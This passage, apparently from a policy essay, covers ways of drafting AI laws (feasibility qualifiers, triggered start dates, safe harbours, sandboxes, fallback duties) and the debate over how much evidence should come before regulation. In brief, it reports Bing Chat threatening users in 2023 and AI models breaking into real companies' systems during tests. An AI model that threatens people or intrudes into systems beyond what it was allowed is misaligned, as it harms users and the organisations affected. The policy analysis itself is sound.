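| Fallback duty | "If marking proves infeasible, the developer shall keep a searchable log of outputs." | The firm, which pays for the log, and the public, which gets weaker protection |

A findings clause states a law's factual premises openly, so they are harder to overlook and opponents have a specific claim to disprove. It can also matter in court, because the US Supreme Court said in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) that a law which depends on certain facts may cease to operate when those facts change. But legislators can write a convenient finding without evidence, and judges are often reluctant to contradict them. Findings are harder to invent when they include a number and a source.

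Feasibility qualifiers stop the law from punishing firms for failing to do the impossible. But a firm that hasn't tried could plead infeasibility, so the model wording leaves the decision to the agency. It also matters whether feasibility is judged by present or future technology. The European Commission reads the qualifier in Article 50(2) as referring to technology available now, which gives companies little reason to develop anything new. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act made the EPA look ahead, while still not requiring the impossible. They told it to require the greatest reduction in emissions from non-road engines achievable with technology it determined "will be available" when the standards applied.

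A law can tie a duty's start date to a technical event so that the duty doesn't apply before firms are able to meet it. Whoever controls the event then controls when the duty starts, which was a weakness of the EU's proposal to link the start of its high-risk AI rules to the availability of technical standards. Regulated firms shouldn't be able to delay the event, and the law needs a final start date in case the event never happens.

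A law can deal with thresholds that become outdated, such as those for training compute, by letting an agency update them. This can also move a decision from a public vote to a rulemaking that mostly lobbyists follow. The airbag case suggests letting the agency change the figure but not the deadline.

Expiry dates protect against a law staying in force after its premise no longer holds. But opponents can make the law lapse by blocking a renewal vote, and supporters can renew it without looking at the evidence. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 PATRIOT Act an expiry date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry dates also work poorly in technology-forcing laws, because a company that expects the duty to disappear will not spend years preparing for it.

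A safe harbour treats a firm as compliant if it takes specified steps. It protects careful firms from being judged with hindsight and gives small companies a clear list to follow. Firms can abuse it by continuing to rely on a listed test after attackers have learned to defeat it. California chose a weaker version in SB 813, under which a recognised audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case. A legislature that wants a full safe harbour could let the agency withdraw a test as soon as someone shows it no longer works.

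In a pilot, some firms perform the duty before the rest. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises firms while they try out a product, usually with some relief from penalties. Both protect against a large-scale failure. The EPA's California limits were an unusually good pilot because every manufacturer had to take part and ordinary customers drove the cars. Sandboxes normally attract volunteers, whose results may not apply to other firms, and a company may advertise its participation as official approval. Article 57 of the AI Act sensibly exempts firms that follow the agreed plan in good faith from administrative fines but leaves them liable for damage to other people.

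A fallback duty keeps some protection in place if firms can't meet the main one, as the EPA's interim limits did in 1973. It lowers C in the formula, so a legislature can act on a less certain premise. Firms will abuse the fallback if it is much cheaper than the main duty, because they then gain by failing to meet the main one.

Of these devices, AI laws have relied most on feasibility qualifiers, later start dates and presumptions of compliance, all of which leave most of the loss with the public. That can be fair where nobody could have done better, but it makes more sense for a firm to bear some of the loss if it can improve the technology or find out whether the premise is true. Late relief also hurts companies that prepared on time, a loss the table leaves out. A company that prepared its hiring software for the EU's original date of August 2026 paid for work that its competitors could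 put off for 16 months, a disadvantage much like the one the court had feared for Ford.

### How much evidence should come first

All these devices are for legislatures that have decided to act, but researchers disagree about how much evidence a legislature should have first. In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that AI policy should draw on evidence and help produce it faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also recommended considering marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

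One suggestion useful to drafters is an "if-then" protocol, in which a legislature agrees in advance what it will do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on the response. The protocol works like a start date tied to a technical event and has the same weakness, since somebody has to look for the evidence and report it honestly.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had criticised an earlier, 2024 version of the proposal five months before. That version held that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before "highly committal" policy is adopted. Casper and colleagues replied that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used such demands to delay regulation for years. They also objected that five of that version's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The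 *Science* article lists its authors' outside positions and acknowledges the tobacco precedent, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest.

The more important argument in Casper and colleagues is that waiting won't fill the gaps in the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, so a legislature that waits for evidence depends on those with the most reason not to produce it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but published no report on its cause. Standard legal advice also warns firms against writing down dangers, because a court might later read about them.

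They propose separating substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. They argue that thin evidence can justify delaying a ban, but is a reason to quickly require developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one as of February 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that cover several more.

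This distinction is helpful, but it doesn't separate safe premises from doubtful ones. The 15 measures include independent risk assessments and labelling AI content, with watermarks among the methods. Both are process rules, but their premises hold only within limits. Protecting whistleblowers requires almost no technical premise, and reporting a known incident requires few, so a legislature can most safely adopt those duties first. Process rules can also cause harm beyond extra paperwork if people mistake a completed form for proof of safety.

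Evidence can also arrive faster than a legislature can act. The *Science* article listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with only partial evidence. Fourteen months later, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. These were accidents, not criminal attacks, but a bill drafted on the 2025 evidence would already have needed revision.

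Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* draws the opposite conclusion from such rapid change, that lawmakers should seldom write special rules for a technology they can't forecast. In Dickinson's view, early statutes fix today's designs in place, large companies shape the statutes to suit themselves, and agencies find them slow to revise. Dickinson's example is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson would rely instead on general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, and let courts adapt it case by case.

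The 10²⁶ compute threshold spread from a now-revoked executive order to three state laws, which supports the worry that laws fix early choices in place. But general law has technical premises too. A person who sues over harm from an AI system has to show what caused it, often with records that only the developer holds. Courts in Munich and London have also disagreed on whether models contain the works they were trained on. General law is better suited to harm with an identifiable victim and culprit. Nobody in Los Angeles could have sued the particular driver whose exhaust made them ill, and the Justice Department accused carmakers of agreeing to go slowly on pollution controls while they were free to choose their own pace.
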